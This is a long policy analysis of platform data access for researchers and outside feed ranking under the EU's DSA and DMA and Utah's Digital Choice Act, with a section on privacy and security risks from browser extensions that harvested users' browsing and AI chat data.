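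The application form also asked about board members and indirect sources of funding. Two researchers told the Commission they feared that X was identifying who funds research on platforms, a reasonable worry given that X had sued some of its critics. X said it was cautious because people posing as researchers might pass data to competitors or hostile governments. The Commission pointed out that X sells access to the same API at a price hostile governments can afford.

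X had three employees reviewing applications part-time. They left some applicants without a reply for over a month, and most rejection emails used a template that gave no specific reasons. X argued that the Act doesn't require detailed reasons. Its broadest defense was that Article 40 could not yet be enforced, because the Commission had not issued detailed rules for it. The Commission answered that those rules concern internal data, and that Article 40(12) applies without them.

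Successful applicants received a standard quota of a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter had offered. X noted that one project had asked for only 250,000 and that other platforms were stricter. The Commission replied that a small project's needs do not show what a large one needs, and that researchers are entitled to whatever their work reasonably requires. One researcher told X in March 2024 that the quota was too small and apparently still had no decision in late September.

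The Commission dropped one of its objections, that X limited access to six months, after X explained how researchers could get extensions.

### The ban on independent collection

X's terms of service forbid "crawling or scraping the Services in any form, for any purpose" without written consent. According to the Commission, paragraph 12 requires platforms to provide public data and bars them from using their terms to stop qualified researchers from collecting it themselves.

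The Commission gave two reasons why an API is not enough. Researchers need data from another source to check whether the API is accurate. They also need to see how X's ranking system responds to user actions such as following a politician, and the API doesn't show this. X's ban did harm even when unenforced, because university ethics boards are reluctant to approve research that breaks a platform's terms.

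X answered that its ban was not absolute because researchers could ask for permission, and that nobody had. The Commission replied that X had never advertised this option, and that making researchers ask for something the law already allows causes undue delay. X also argued that scraping strains its servers, exposes users to surveillance and interferes with its property rights. But the Commission wanted an exemption only for qualified researchers, and X may still use technical checks to find and stop everyone else.

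X's strongest argument is that paragraph 12 does not mention a right to scrape. The statement that platforms "should not prevent" researchers from using public data comes from a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret an EU law but does not bind anyone by itself. The Commission's best reply is that if some public data are available only by scraping, a platform that forbids scraping is withholding them.

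Marsh and Seiling conclude that qualified researchers may now scrape without asking first. If X detects and blocks them, they would have to contact the company and show that they qualify. This is much better than the threat of a lawsuit, but a team could still lose weeks of data during an election.

### The appeal and the next steps

X has challenged the decision in the EU's courts. The challenge does not by itself suspend the decision, but X can provide a financial guarantee instead of paying the fine immediately. The finding on scraping looks more vulnerable than those on location and affiliation, where X added conditions that the law does not contain. The finding on fees may also be open to dispute, because Article 40 doesn't mention costs. The Commission argued that X's prices were still unlawful because they were high enough to keep qualified researchers from using public data.

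X also had to submit a plan for fixing researcher access by mid-April 2026. A board of national regulators gives its opinion on the plan before the Commission sets a deadline for compliance (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). If X does not comply, the Commission can impose further penalties for each day of delay.

The decision binds only X, but the Commission has also opened investigations into researcher access at Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu. It issued preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025, according to *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a note by the law firm Schjødt.

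### What the decision means for browser extensions

The Commission did not decide whether a personalized feed counts as publicly accessible data. Most posts in an X feed are public, but only one user sees that selection in that order.

The Commission's reasoning favors researchers who set up their own test accounts. One reason it gave for allowing independent data collection was to test how certain actions "influence user timelines", and timelines are personalized. Anyone can open an account and see the feed it produces, so there is a good case for calling that feed public.

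It is less clear whether paragraph 12 covers a volunteer's feed. It should cover the public posts in the feed but not those from private accounts. The order of the posts is harder to classify because X shows it only to the volunteer. A court might accept the volunteer's consent as sufficient, or it might rule that paragraph 12 covers the posts but not their order. The second ruling would be of little use to anyone studying ranking.

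The volunteers' position is also unclear. The Commission told X to stop forbidding qualified researchers from collecting public data. A browser extension, however, collects data through the accounts and browsers of volunteers, most of whom are not researchers. X could argue that the volunteers are breaking its terms even if the researchers are not. The decision does not rule out this reading, although accepting it would undermine the decision.

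Terms of service can still forbid commercial tools. Article 40 would not have protected BrandTotal, and it would not protect a company selling a competing ranking service.

Tools that change a feed gain much less from Article 40. Piccardi and colleagues' extension read the posts X sent and then reordered them. In the EU, paragraph 12 could protect the reading, at least for public posts, but X could still prohibit the reordering. The experiment's purpose would probably qualify, since hostility between parties is relevant to elections and public debate. But a qualifying purpose only entitles researchers to access data, not to modify the service, even for volunteers who have agreed.

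The Digital Services Act gives users one way to change their feeds, by choosing an option that does not rely on profiling. The platform designs that option, but users can go to court if it is inadequate. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case in which the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom forced Meta to change how Facebook and Instagram offer the option in the Netherlands. A right to install someone else's ranking would need a different legal basis, such as the interoperability duties in the Digital Markets Act.

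### Vetted access to internal data

Under the procedure for internal data, a regulator decides who qualifies, which corrects the main flaw in paragraph 12. Once a coordinator approves a request, the platform must supply the data. It can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger its security or trade secrets.

This route could be far more valuable than scraping for research on ranking. A vetted researcher could ask for a sample of the posts that X's system considered for users' feeds, including those it rejected, along with their scores. Browser extensions cannot collect this data. X might say that it does not keep such records, and outsiders would struggle to check.

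The procedure took full effect more than two years after paragraph 12 began to apply to X, and Marsh and Seiling still described it as a rollout in February 2026. They expected the coordinators' decisions to set precedents on questions such as what counts as adequate data protection, which could also help people applying for public data. There was little evidence at that point of whether platforms would hand over useful data promptly.

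### TikTok's "For You" feed

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed breaches the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more videos on topics such as sadness, isolation or body image as a user interacts with them. The Commission considers this repetition potentially harmful to mental health, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

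Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the case against TikTok rests on duties to assess and effectively reduce systemic risks. These duties go further than Article 40 because they allow the Commission to demand changes to the ranking. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026), and can contest them before any final decision. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and notes that none has yet had far-reaching consequences for the company.

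In its notice, the Commission didn't identify the evidence for its November finding. If outside studies of TikTok's feed had led to the finding, the case would show outside observation leading to regulatory compulsion. In February 2026, in the same investigation, the Commission based a finding about TikTok's addictive design on the company's internal data and risk reports, published research, and interviews with experts. Outside research may well have contributed in November too, but published research on compulsive use is different from a record of what TikTok showed people.

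Such records could fill a gap in TikTok's account. Isola found that TikTok's 2025 risk report describes models that break up runs of similar videos but omits how much repetition the company tolerates. TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk by citing removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals are poor evidence because the models deal with videos that are allowed to stay up. Donated viewing histories could show how often people receive a fifth video in a row on the same sad theme, and test accounts could show what triggers the sequence.

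The X decision is a clearer example of outside observation contributing to a penalty, although it concerns ads. Fabbri reports that the Commission cited a study by the Institut des Systèmes Complexes, a French research institute. The study compared the ads that a sample of French users had seen on X with the company's public archive, which contained only 58% of them. The Commission's own research supported the result, and it fined X €35 million for its failures over the archive. But a missing ad is much easier to prove than a harmful pattern of recommendations. Fabbri suggests that more complex tasks, such as proving that TikTok's feed has addictive features, may require investigative tools that the Commission did not use against X.

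## Interoperability duties in the EU and Utah

The EU's Digital Markets Act and Utah's Digital Choice Act require platforms to work with outside services, but neither requires them to accept outside ranking of their feeds.

### Three different duties

Suppose Ana uses Instagram. Data portability would let her take her photos and contact list to another service. A duty to connect networks would let her move to a rival such as Mastodon and still see and reply to her friends' Instagram posts. A duty to admit outside ranking would let her stay on Instagram while a newspaper or charity ranked the posts in her feed. EU officials use the term "horizontal interoperability" for links between similar services, as in the second case, and "vertical interoperability" for links between a platform and an add-on, as in the third.

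| | Moving a user's data | Connecting two networks | Outside ranking of a platform's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Required | Required for messaging only | Not required |
| Utah's act, from July 2027 | Required | Required in one direction: platforms must send data but need not accept any | Not required |

Connecting social networks could indirectly allow one network to rank posts from another. If Mastodon received posts from Ana's Instagram friends, it could show her those posts in any order. But she would have to use a different app, and Mastodon might not receive the posts by strangers that Instagram would have recommended.

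The two laws also cover different companies. The Digital Markets Act applies only to gatekeepers, which the European Commission designates service by service. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists four designated social networks (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok) and counts YouTube separately as a video-sharing service. X is not on the list, so it has none of these duties. Utah's act sets no minimum size, so it would cover X and much smaller networks, but only for users in Utah.

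### Portability under Article 6(9)

Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to let users transfer their data, free of charge and in real time, to themselves or to an outside company they authorize. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published with the review, describes the tools the companies have built. Meta's users can choose where the company sends their data, how often, and for how long, up to three years. The shortest interval listed is one day, which is hard to reconcile with "real time". Google lets an outside company make a single request that also covers future data.

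About 40 outside companies had connected to gatekeepers' tools by April 2026, and the Commission says thousands of people were using the tools to download their data. These figures cover search engines and online shops as well as social networks. They are tiny compared with the gatekeepers' audiences, since a service normally needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to qualify. Lack of awareness may be part of the reason. The Commission acknowledges that people and small businesses often don't know what the law offers them.

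Most of the companies it names help people manage or share their own data, and researchers can use the same right to collect donated data. The right would be less useful to a ranking service. Ana's old likes could help the service learn her tastes, but it would have none of the new posts Instagram was about to show her. Its information about her could also be a day old, while Instagram can respond to what she tapped a moment ago.

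### Messaging under Article 7

Article 7 requires gatekeepers to connect their messaging services with those of rivals that ask. It currently applies only to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta had to publish its technical and commercial terms for connecting, starting with one-to-one messages in 2024. It added group chats in September 2025 and must add voice and video calls by September 2027.

The first two services to connect with WhatsApp, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025. BirdyChat combines messaging with office tools, and Haiket focuses on voice messages, which it transcribes as people speak. The European Commission took the launches as confirmation of demand, but said other providers that had expressed interest had still not connected.

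Connected Places' *EU Regulation Won't Save Open Social Networks* blames Meta's terms for the failure to connect WhatsApp with Matrix, an open messaging network. Its author reports holding a test phone in 2024 on which the two worked together fully. But Meta wanted the IP address of every Matrix user who connected, to check that the person was in Europe. Matrix does not track those addresses and decided not to launch the connection. Meta has some reason to check, since its duty covers only users in the EU, but the requirement shuts out services that avoid collecting such data.

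The newsletter is strongly critical of Meta, and this is only one case. But if the account is accurate, at least one established provider had working technology and stayed out because of the terms, so low take-up is poor evidence that few people want connected messaging.

### Why the EU left out social networks

During the negotiations over the Digital Markets Act, the European Parliament wanted to require interoperability for both messaging and social networks. The compromise covered only messaging but obliged the Commission to reconsider social networks later, according to CERRE's *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission decided it was too early to include them.

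It gave two reasons. Article 7 had not applied to messaging for long enough to judge, and a study by an outside contractor, the German research institute WIK, had found greater technical difficulties for social networks and limited demand. WIK had reviewed the technology, interviewed companies and civil society groups, and surveyed consumers in all 27 EU countries. Its *Study of interoperability tools in the digital single market* concludes that connecting social networks is feasible, but that the messaging rules would not fit them because social networks differ from one another much more than messaging services do. Text messages work in much the same way on any service, unlike TikTok videos, LinkedIn job notices and Facebook events.

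WIK also found a risk that a badly designed rule would strengthen the gatekeepers. If Facebook's users could follow people on smaller networks without leaving Facebook, they would have less reason to try those networks. EFF emphasizes the opposite effect, that people could leave Facebook without losing touch with their friends. Both could happen, and which effect was larger would depend partly on whether the smaller networks offered something besides their posts, such as a better feed.

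The Commission's staff document reports that consumers were more interested in adding outside services to a platform than in connecting two networks, though companies were less clear about how either would be useful. This is the most relevant finding for middleware, but the main report leaves it out and mentions only the limited demand for connecting networks. Although the omission is understandable, because the law specifically called for an assessment of extending Article 7, it means that the Commission rejected a duty to connect networks without giving much attention to outside ranking.

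The study considered letting people choose the ranking system for their feeds. In a passage quoted by Gript, an Irish news site hostile to the idea, an organization representing users says people should have this choice, as they do on Bluesky. The organization expected this to take significant investment and hard negotiation, but thought it worthwhile as protection from "toxic algorithms".

### The argument about demand

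EFF disagreed with the Commission, arguing that demand will not appear at scale until people see real progress toward interoperability. It also called complexity a weak excuse, because the internet already runs on complex connected systems. Connected Places added that surveys are a poor guide to demand for something unfamiliar. People who have never read a Mastodon user's posts from another app may struggle to say whether they would want to.

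The consumer organization BEUC called social media "the next frontier" for the law, according to Kirkwood's *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026). The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wanted the rules extended as soon as possible. But another consumer group, Euroconsumers, had warned in *Reimagining interoperability* (2025) that an extension might be inadvisable because of the technical, security and privacy problems. It also noted that few outside services had connected even to messaging.

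The critics are right that a survey about a hypothetical service is weak evidence. But a regulator could use their argument to justify almost any mandate, however few people wanted the result. Use of outside feeds on Bluesky suggests real demand from a minority, which might be enough to justify a modest duty but probably not to transform the market.

The Commission has promised to keep monitoring demand, and its next review is due in 2029. It may face the same difficulty then, because people still won't have been able to try third-party ranking on Facebook or TikTok.

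### A proposal for outside ranking

In *Opening Social Media* (2026), the Future of Technology Institute, a think tank, recommends a more direct route, extending Article 6(7). That article requires companies such as Apple and Google to give outside developers the same access to their operating systems as their own services have. Applied to Instagram, the principle would let an outside ranking service use the profiles, posts and connections that Instagram's own ranking uses.

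FOTI argues that this would not need a new law. The Commission would first investigate whether the platforms' control keeps out competitors. If so, it could extend the duty through a delegated act, which can update parts of an existing law. FOTI points to Tournesol, which recommends YouTube videos based on its community's votes but cannot offer its service across YouTube because it lacks access.

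The proposal matches the Stanford idea much better than Article 7 does. For example, DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) supported algorithms that favor social dialogue and quality journalism, but its first suggestion was to extend Article 7. That extension would have let such algorithms access Facebook's posts only through a rival network.

Experience with operating systems suggests that access would come slowly. The European Commission cites Apple's report of 102 interoperability requests between May and December 2025. Apple had released solutions for 22 requests. Google had received more than 50 requests and had released no solutions. The Commission issued two decisions specifying what Apple must do, and Apple appealed both. Some requests may have been unreasonable, so these figures don't show how often the companies broke the law. But a small ranking service might run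 out of money before it received a usable connection.

### Utah's Digital Choice Act

Utah passed its act in 2025 and rewrote much of it a year later, before it took effect. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), also known as H.B. 408, postponed the act's effective date from July 2026 to July 2027.

Under the amended text, a social media company must build an interface that lets users share their personal data with other social media services and lets outsiders receive that data with the user's permission. The company must use an open protocol, meaning a public technical standard without license fees or patent restrictions, and send new data continuously. It cannot favor one social media service over another, but it can charge a reasonable fee for heavy use. When users request a copy of their data, the company must provide it within five business days.

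The act includes a user's "social graph" in this data, meaning the person's connections, posts, and reactions to other people's posts. The original definition in the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2025) also covered other people's responses to the user's posts, unless those people had made them private. H.B. 408 removed those responses and requires consent before one user's data can be transferred as part of another user's social graph.

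Another change made the duty one-way. The 2025 text described a protocol through which services could "access, contribute to, and synchronize" a person's data. H.B. 408 kept only "access" and added that no company has to receive data through the interface. If Ana moved to Mastodon, Instagram would have to send her data there. But it could refuse to display comments she wrote on Mastodon in reply to her friends' Instagram posts, so she would still have to open Instagram to talk to them.

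### What a ranking service could demand in Utah

Suppose Ana lives in Utah and authorizes an outside service to rank her Instagram feed. The table shows what the act would entitle the service to receive.

| What the service would want | What Instagram would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Ana's posts, likes and comments | These, with updates as they happen |
| The accounts she follows | The list, but possibly without Utah users who had not consented |
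| Her friends' new posts | Only those of friends in Utah who also authorized the service |
| Posts by strangers that Instagram might recommend | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Instagram's predictions about what she will like | Nothing |
| A place in Instagram's app for the new feed | Nothing |

The third row is the biggest obstacle. If Ana follows 200 people, 80 of whom live in Utah, and 5% of those 80 authorize the service, the service can demand the posts of four people. The act defines a user as someone located in Utah, so the service cannot demand the posts of the other 120, even if they want to take part.

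A service cannot demand even the public posts of people who have not authorized it. This protects friends' privacy more strictly than Fukuyama's proposal to withhold privately shared posts, but it leaves the service almost nothing to rank.

Researchers would also gain little from the act. It gives outsiders access to data that the user created, which probably doesn't include a record of what Instagram showed her. It also exempts "proprietary algorithms, ranking systems, or other internal operating mechanisms" and anything the company has inferred about a user.

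One provision in the 2025 version might have helped. It would have required a company to offer other social media companies a "functionally equivalent version" of the internal interfaces it had built for its own services. If Instagram's app uses such an interface to request a batch of posts, a competitor could have argued for similar access and then applied its own ranking. The argument might have failed, because the text already exempted ranking systems and a company that only ranked posts might not have counted as a social media company. H.B. 408 settled the question in the platforms' favor by deleting the provision.

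Utah's consumer protection agency can impose fines of up to $2,500 for each violation of the act and ask a court to order compliance. H.B. 408 did not change those powers. The amended act could make it easier to leave a platform, but it would do very little to change or reveal how the platform ranks posts.

### The ACCESS Act

The ACCESS Act, a federal bill introduced in 2019 by Senators Mark Warner, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, came closer to the middleware idea. It would have required portability, interoperability and "delegatability" from platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States. Delegatability meant that users could appoint an outside agent, registered with the Federal Trade Commission, to manage their interactions, content and account settings on the same terms as the users themselves.

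Such an agent could probably have done what Barclay's extension did, since users can unfollow accounts by hand. It could also have sorted the posts the user could see. The bill did not give agents access to the rest of the inventory, so they would have been more like legally protected browser extensions than full replacements for a platform's ranking.

Neither that bill nor a 2021 House version became law. The House version, which the Judiciary Committee approved, kept the duties on portability and interoperability but dropped delegation.

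### Whose speech is a feed?

An American law that required outside ranking would face a constitutional challenge. The leading case concerns laws that Texas and Florida passed in 2021 to restrict how large platforms moderate users' posts. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and CCIA, sued to block what they called "must-carry" laws.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not considered everything the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also gave guidance on main feeds such as Facebook's. A platform that selects and orders posts by its own standards is engaging in expression, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles, and a state may not override those choices merely because it wants a better balance of opinions. The Florida case is still going. Masnick and Gellis report in *facial challenge*,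 a collection of Techdirt posts, that by June 2026 the trial judge had refused to rule for either side without a trial.

Platforms could argue that a duty to admit outside ranking also interferes with their expression. If Facebook demotes posts claiming that vaccines cause autism and an outside service puts them at the top, Facebook would have to help deliver a feed that contradicts its own judgment, perhaps inside its own app. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make a utility company include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. Facebook could argue that making it carry an outside service's ranking in its app is similar.

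Supporters of middleware can answer, as Hogg and colleagues do, that Facebook could keep offering its own feed. An outside feed would appear under its provider's name and only to people who had chosen it, so few users would mistake it for Facebook's opinion. The Texas and Florida laws, by contrast, restricted what platforms could do with their own feeds. Supporters could also cite the Supreme Court's 1997 decision upholding a law that required cable companies to carry local television stations. That law aimed to preserve competition and applied regardless of the stations' views.

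Another argument is based on a footnote in *Moody*, where the majority left open whether its reasoning applies to feeds that respond "solely" to users' online behavior. X's ranking relies heavily on such behavior, but a court could reasonably treat the choice of weights and filters as X's own editorial policy. This argument therefore looks weaker than the one about user choice.

The result would probably depend on what the law required a platform to do. A duty to send posts to a separate app would interfere least with the platform's expression, while a duty to display the outside feed in the platform's own app would be harder to defend. Utah's amended act is safer than either on this point because it requires companies to transfer users' own data and does not regulate ranking.

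A legislature would also risk losing in court if it justified the law by the Stanford group's concern about platforms' political power, because the majority in *Moody* rejected a similar attempt to correct the balance of opinion. The legislature would do better to argue that users cannot easily leave a dominant platform and that outside developers cannot compete on it.

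## Security and privacy risks of third-party access

A law that opens platforms to outside services would also let in careless and dishonest ones. The best-known abuse of outside access, the Cambridge Analytica scandal, happened through a channel that Facebook itself provided.

### Cambridge Analytica

In the summer of 2014, a Facebook app called "thisisyourdigitallife" paid people a small fee to answer questions about their personalities. Its developer, Aleksandr Kogan, was working with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. According to the FTC, the app collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 users in the United States and from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, or roughly 200 friends per user. Kogan and the firm used the data to train an algorithm that scored people's personalities, then matched the scores with voter records for political advertising.

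Nobody asked the friends for consent, and the app misled users to get theirs. Almost half of the users at first refused to share their profiles. The app then began promising not to download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it collected ID numbers that linked to their profiles. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year.

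In 2018, Facebook said Cambridge Analytica might have obtained data on up to 87 million people, which TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* noted was a maximum estimate. Facebook later agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's allegations that it had violated an earlier privacy order. The FTC also ordered Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, to delete the data collected through a third-party app.

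*An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) announced nine changes, several of which protected people who had never installed an app. Apps could no longer read the guest lists of events or the member lists of groups. Facebook also turned off search by phone number, because it believed scrapers had used it to copy most people's public profiles. Apps that wanted a user's posts, likes or photos now needed Facebook's approval. *API Updates and Important Changes* (O'Neil, 2019) announced the removal of more APIs and warned that Facebook might ban personality quizzes. When Facebook closed the NYU researchers' accounts in 2021, it cited the privacy program set up in response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

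The changes addressed a real danger, but they also gave Facebook a veto over almost every outside tool that used its APIs. The scandal is a strong argument for strict conditions on any law that requires platforms to open their APIs, but a weaker one against browser extensions, because Kogan did not use them.

### What a feed extension can read

Extensions carry a different risk because browsers grant them access by website, not by purpose. An extension that reorders a Facebook feed needs permission to read and change Facebook's pages, some of which show the user's private messages. Piccardi and colleagues' extension intercepted the data that X sent to the browser but acted only on the "For You" feed. The researchers set that limit in their code, and the browser would also have let the extension read direct messages that the user opened.

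An extension with access to one site cannot follow the user to others, but ad blockers and privacy tools have good reason to run on every site, which also lets them record every page a person visits. *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026) describes a test in which a security researcher used only the permissions of a typical ad blocker to take control of the AI assistants in five browser products, including Chrome and Edge. The result suggests that browser permissions are becoming a less reliable guide to what an extension can do.

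### Extensions that harvested data

In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that promises privacy, was copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI assistants. Three other products from the same publisher contained the same code. The four products together had just over 8 million users on Chrome and Edge.

Like the extension in the X experiment, the code intercepted the data that a page exchanges with its website, and it sent copies of every prompt and reply to the company's servers, even when the user had switched off the VPN. The publisher had added the code in July 2025, in an update that browsers installed automatically.

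Koi acknowledges that the company disclosed some of this. The company mentioned AI chats on a new setup screen but presented the monitoring as protection, while its privacy policy stated that it disclosed prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw that screen.

A Californian has filed a proposed class action against the publisher, which denies secretly collecting conversations. Antipov (2026), in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном*, reports that a federal court registered the case on December 3, 2026. Antipov also cautions against counting all 8 million people who installed the software as victims, because some may never have used an AI assistant in that browser. Nobody has publicly established how much data was transferred.

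Other extensions did similar things on a smaller scale. The Hacker News (2026) described two that imitated a legitimate AI sidebar and asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", then took entire conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. According to TechRadar's *This new malware campaign is stealing chat logs via Chrome extensions*, they had about 900,000 users and sent off the data every 30 minutes. Daily Security Review's *PromptSnatcher Extensions Stole AI Chats From 90,000 Users* describes two working ad blockers. 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reported in July that a tool claiming to improve people's prompts had collected chats from about 100,000 users.

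Conversations with AI assistants are especially sensitive because people type in medical symptoms, legal troubles and details about their friends and relatives. But browsing and search records are still a much bigger target. ThaiCERT's *Over 300 Chrome Extensions Found Secretly Harvesting User Data* (2026) describes a group of extensions with 37.4 million downloads, at least 153 of which began sending out browsing histories or searches as soon as people installed them. In October, *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) identified 319 extensions with 13.4 million users that redirected searches, recorded them and earned referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. These figures can't be added together because the lists may overlap and one person may have installed several extensions.

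### Dishonest makers

Official code review has a poor record of catching developers who set out to deceive. Urban VPN Proxy and one of the two fake AI sidebars had Google's "Featured" badge, which the company says it awards only after its staff have reviewed an extension. A review by someone with no stake in the store, such as Mozilla's review of the NYU extension, is probably worth more. Publishing the code also helps if somebody reads it and checks that the store is distributing the same version.

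Narrow permissions limit what a dishonest developer can take. A tool that reorders posts on X does not need access to every website, and users should distrust one that requests it. But even the narrowest permission that lets a tool reorder a feed usually exposes messages on the same site.

Outsiders need to check a maker's promise that an extension processes posts only on the user's own device, and doing so is fairly easy. A reviewer can watch the extension's network traffic to see whether posts leave the computer. The researchers in ThaiCERT's report identified the 153 extensions from their traffic. But when an extension is supposed to send posts to a server for scoring, the traffic looks the same whether the maker deletes the posts afterward or sells them.

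Certification could cover what happens on the server, because an auditor could inspect a company's storage and contracts, which a browser store's review does not cover. Hogg and colleagues compare Apple and Google's sole control over which apps their stores accept, the shared anti-spam standards that internet volunteers maintain, and formal certification schemes, which can require independent audits. Audits cost money, however, and most feed creators on Bluesky can barely pay for their servers. Hogg and colleagues suggest that a few tightly controlled companies could hold the sensitive data, and a larger number of loosely controlled ranking services could work through them.

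Ethics review does little to prevent deliberate deception because it applies mainly to universities. Kogan worked at the University of Cambridge but gathered the data for Cambridge Analytica through a private company.

### Honest makers who are hacked or bought out

An extension that has been safe for years can also become harmful, because whoever controls its updates can change the code it runs on every user's computer. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into giving them access to its Chrome extension, then sent a malicious version to the extension's roughly 400,000 users. Someone who buys a popular extension gets the same control without hacking anything.

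Two later cases are harder to classify because the articles describing them do not establish whether the extensions' original makers were hacked, sold the extensions or planned the abuse from the start. ModHeader, a tool with over 1.6 million downloads, contained hidden code for collecting the names of the sites people visited, according to SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026). The collection was switched off by default, but the extension also displayed unwanted ads. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) describes a campaign involving 19 extensions.

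Some makers plan to send out malicious updates from the start. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes a group called ShadyPanda that published legitimate extensions for seven years, building trust and an audience, before sending out malicious updates. To a user, this looks the same as a takeover, so a maker's reputation is poor protection against either.

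Every version of an extension would need its own code review, because an update can add unreviewed code, and any certificate should lapse when the extension changes owners. Narrow permissions are more useful because they limit what both the original developer and an intruder can do. If an update requires broader access, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees, although many people may agree without reading the request.

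Processing posts on the user's device also limits the damage from a hack. A hacker can't steal posts that the extension's maker never received, but one who controls the updates can start collecting new ones. For researchers, the simplest precaution is to have volunteers remove the extension when the study ends. An ethics board could require this, along with a date for deleting the data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends that companies let employees install only approved extensions, but volunteers for feed research mostly use their own computers.

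### People who never agreed

Even an honest and secure tool can harm people who did not choose it. Suppose a woman tells her Facebook friends that she has cancer, and one of them uses an outside service to rank his feed. The service has to read her post to rank it. She meant the post only for her friends, unlike someone who posts publicly on X or Bluesky.

Most safeguards against bad developers do not protect her, because the extension has only the permission it needs and a reviewer would find that its code works as described. Requiring her consent would protect her, but Utah's version of that rule would leave a ranking service with almost no posts to rank.

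Processing on the device is the best answer, because her post stays on a computer that was already going to display it. If the post has to leave the device, the extension could first remove her name. Facebook adopted a version of this for groups. Schroepfer's post, as updated in 2022, says that apps can read what members write but cannot see who wrote it unless the member allows it. A model can usually judge whether a post is hostile without knowing the author. But her post might still identify her by mentioning her hospital or her children, and a service that favors close friends would still need to tell authors apart.

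Ethics boards can ask researchers to justify the risk to everyone whose data they collect, so they are better suited to addressing this risk than to preventing dishonesty or hacking. But their rules focus on participants, and commercial ranking services do not have to consult them. A certification scheme could partly address these limits by requiring services to delete posts after scoring them and forbidding any other use.

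### Better scoring or fewer posts sent

Piccardi and colleagues scored posts on servers in the main experiments, despite the usefulness of processing on the device, because large language models judge posts better than models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The difference is particularly large when a post is sarcastic or depends on recent news. At 158 posts a day, the average before the treatment began, the 1,256 people who finished the ten-day study would have sent about 2 million posts to the servers, counting repeats.

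The table compares three designs for one such participant, who sees 17 hostile posts among the 158. The accuracy figures are made up. They assume that the large model recognizes 90% of the hostile posts it receives and the small model 70%. In the mixed design, the small model has the easier task of picking out about 50 posts that might be hostile, and these include 90% of the hostile posts.

| Design | Posts that leave the computer each day | Hostile posts found |
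|---|---|---|
| Large model on a server | 158 | 17 × 0.9 ≈ 15 |
| Small model on the computer selects posts for the large model | 50 | 17 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 14 |
| Small model on the computer | 0 | 17 × 0.7 ≈ 12 |

With these numbers, the mixed design keeps about two-thirds of the posts on participants' computers and misses only one or two additional hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues already used a small model to pick out political posts, so they could have run that step on participants' computers without a new method. It might have been slow on older machines, though, and the posts most likely to leave the computer would be the political ones, which people may least want to share.

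Whether to send posts to a server depends on the platform and the purpose. Sending public posts from X reveals little about their authors, though it does show what the volunteer has been reading. That exposure could be reasonable in an experiment that needs precise measurements, if the volunteer agrees. Using a server would be much harder to justify in a permanent service for private Facebook posts. Small models have improved considerably since 2024, so researchers who want to use a server should test whether they still need one.

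Running the outside service's code on the platform's servers would avoid the trade-off, but the platform would then control the conditions under which the service operated.

### Is security a pretext?

Platforms that restrict third-party access can cite a long record of abuse. Millions of people have installed extensions that harvested their data, many of which claimed to give users more control. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes some that offered to block ads in ChatGPT and instead stole entire conversations. Users who want to change what an AI assistant or a feed displays cannot easily tell such a fake from a real tool, and platforms may not be able to either.

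The companies' conduct makes their concern look selective. Facebook kept friends' data open to existing apps for a year after deciding to end that access. Google gave Urban VPN Proxy a badge while the extension was copying conversations with Google's own assistant. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined 42 AI chat platforms and found that 21 passed conversation titles to outside trackers, while nine passed on users' prompts word for word. Most of those platforms have had no dispute with researchers, so the study is weak evidence about Meta's or X's motives. But it shows that companies that collect sensitive data often share it with outsiders they choose.

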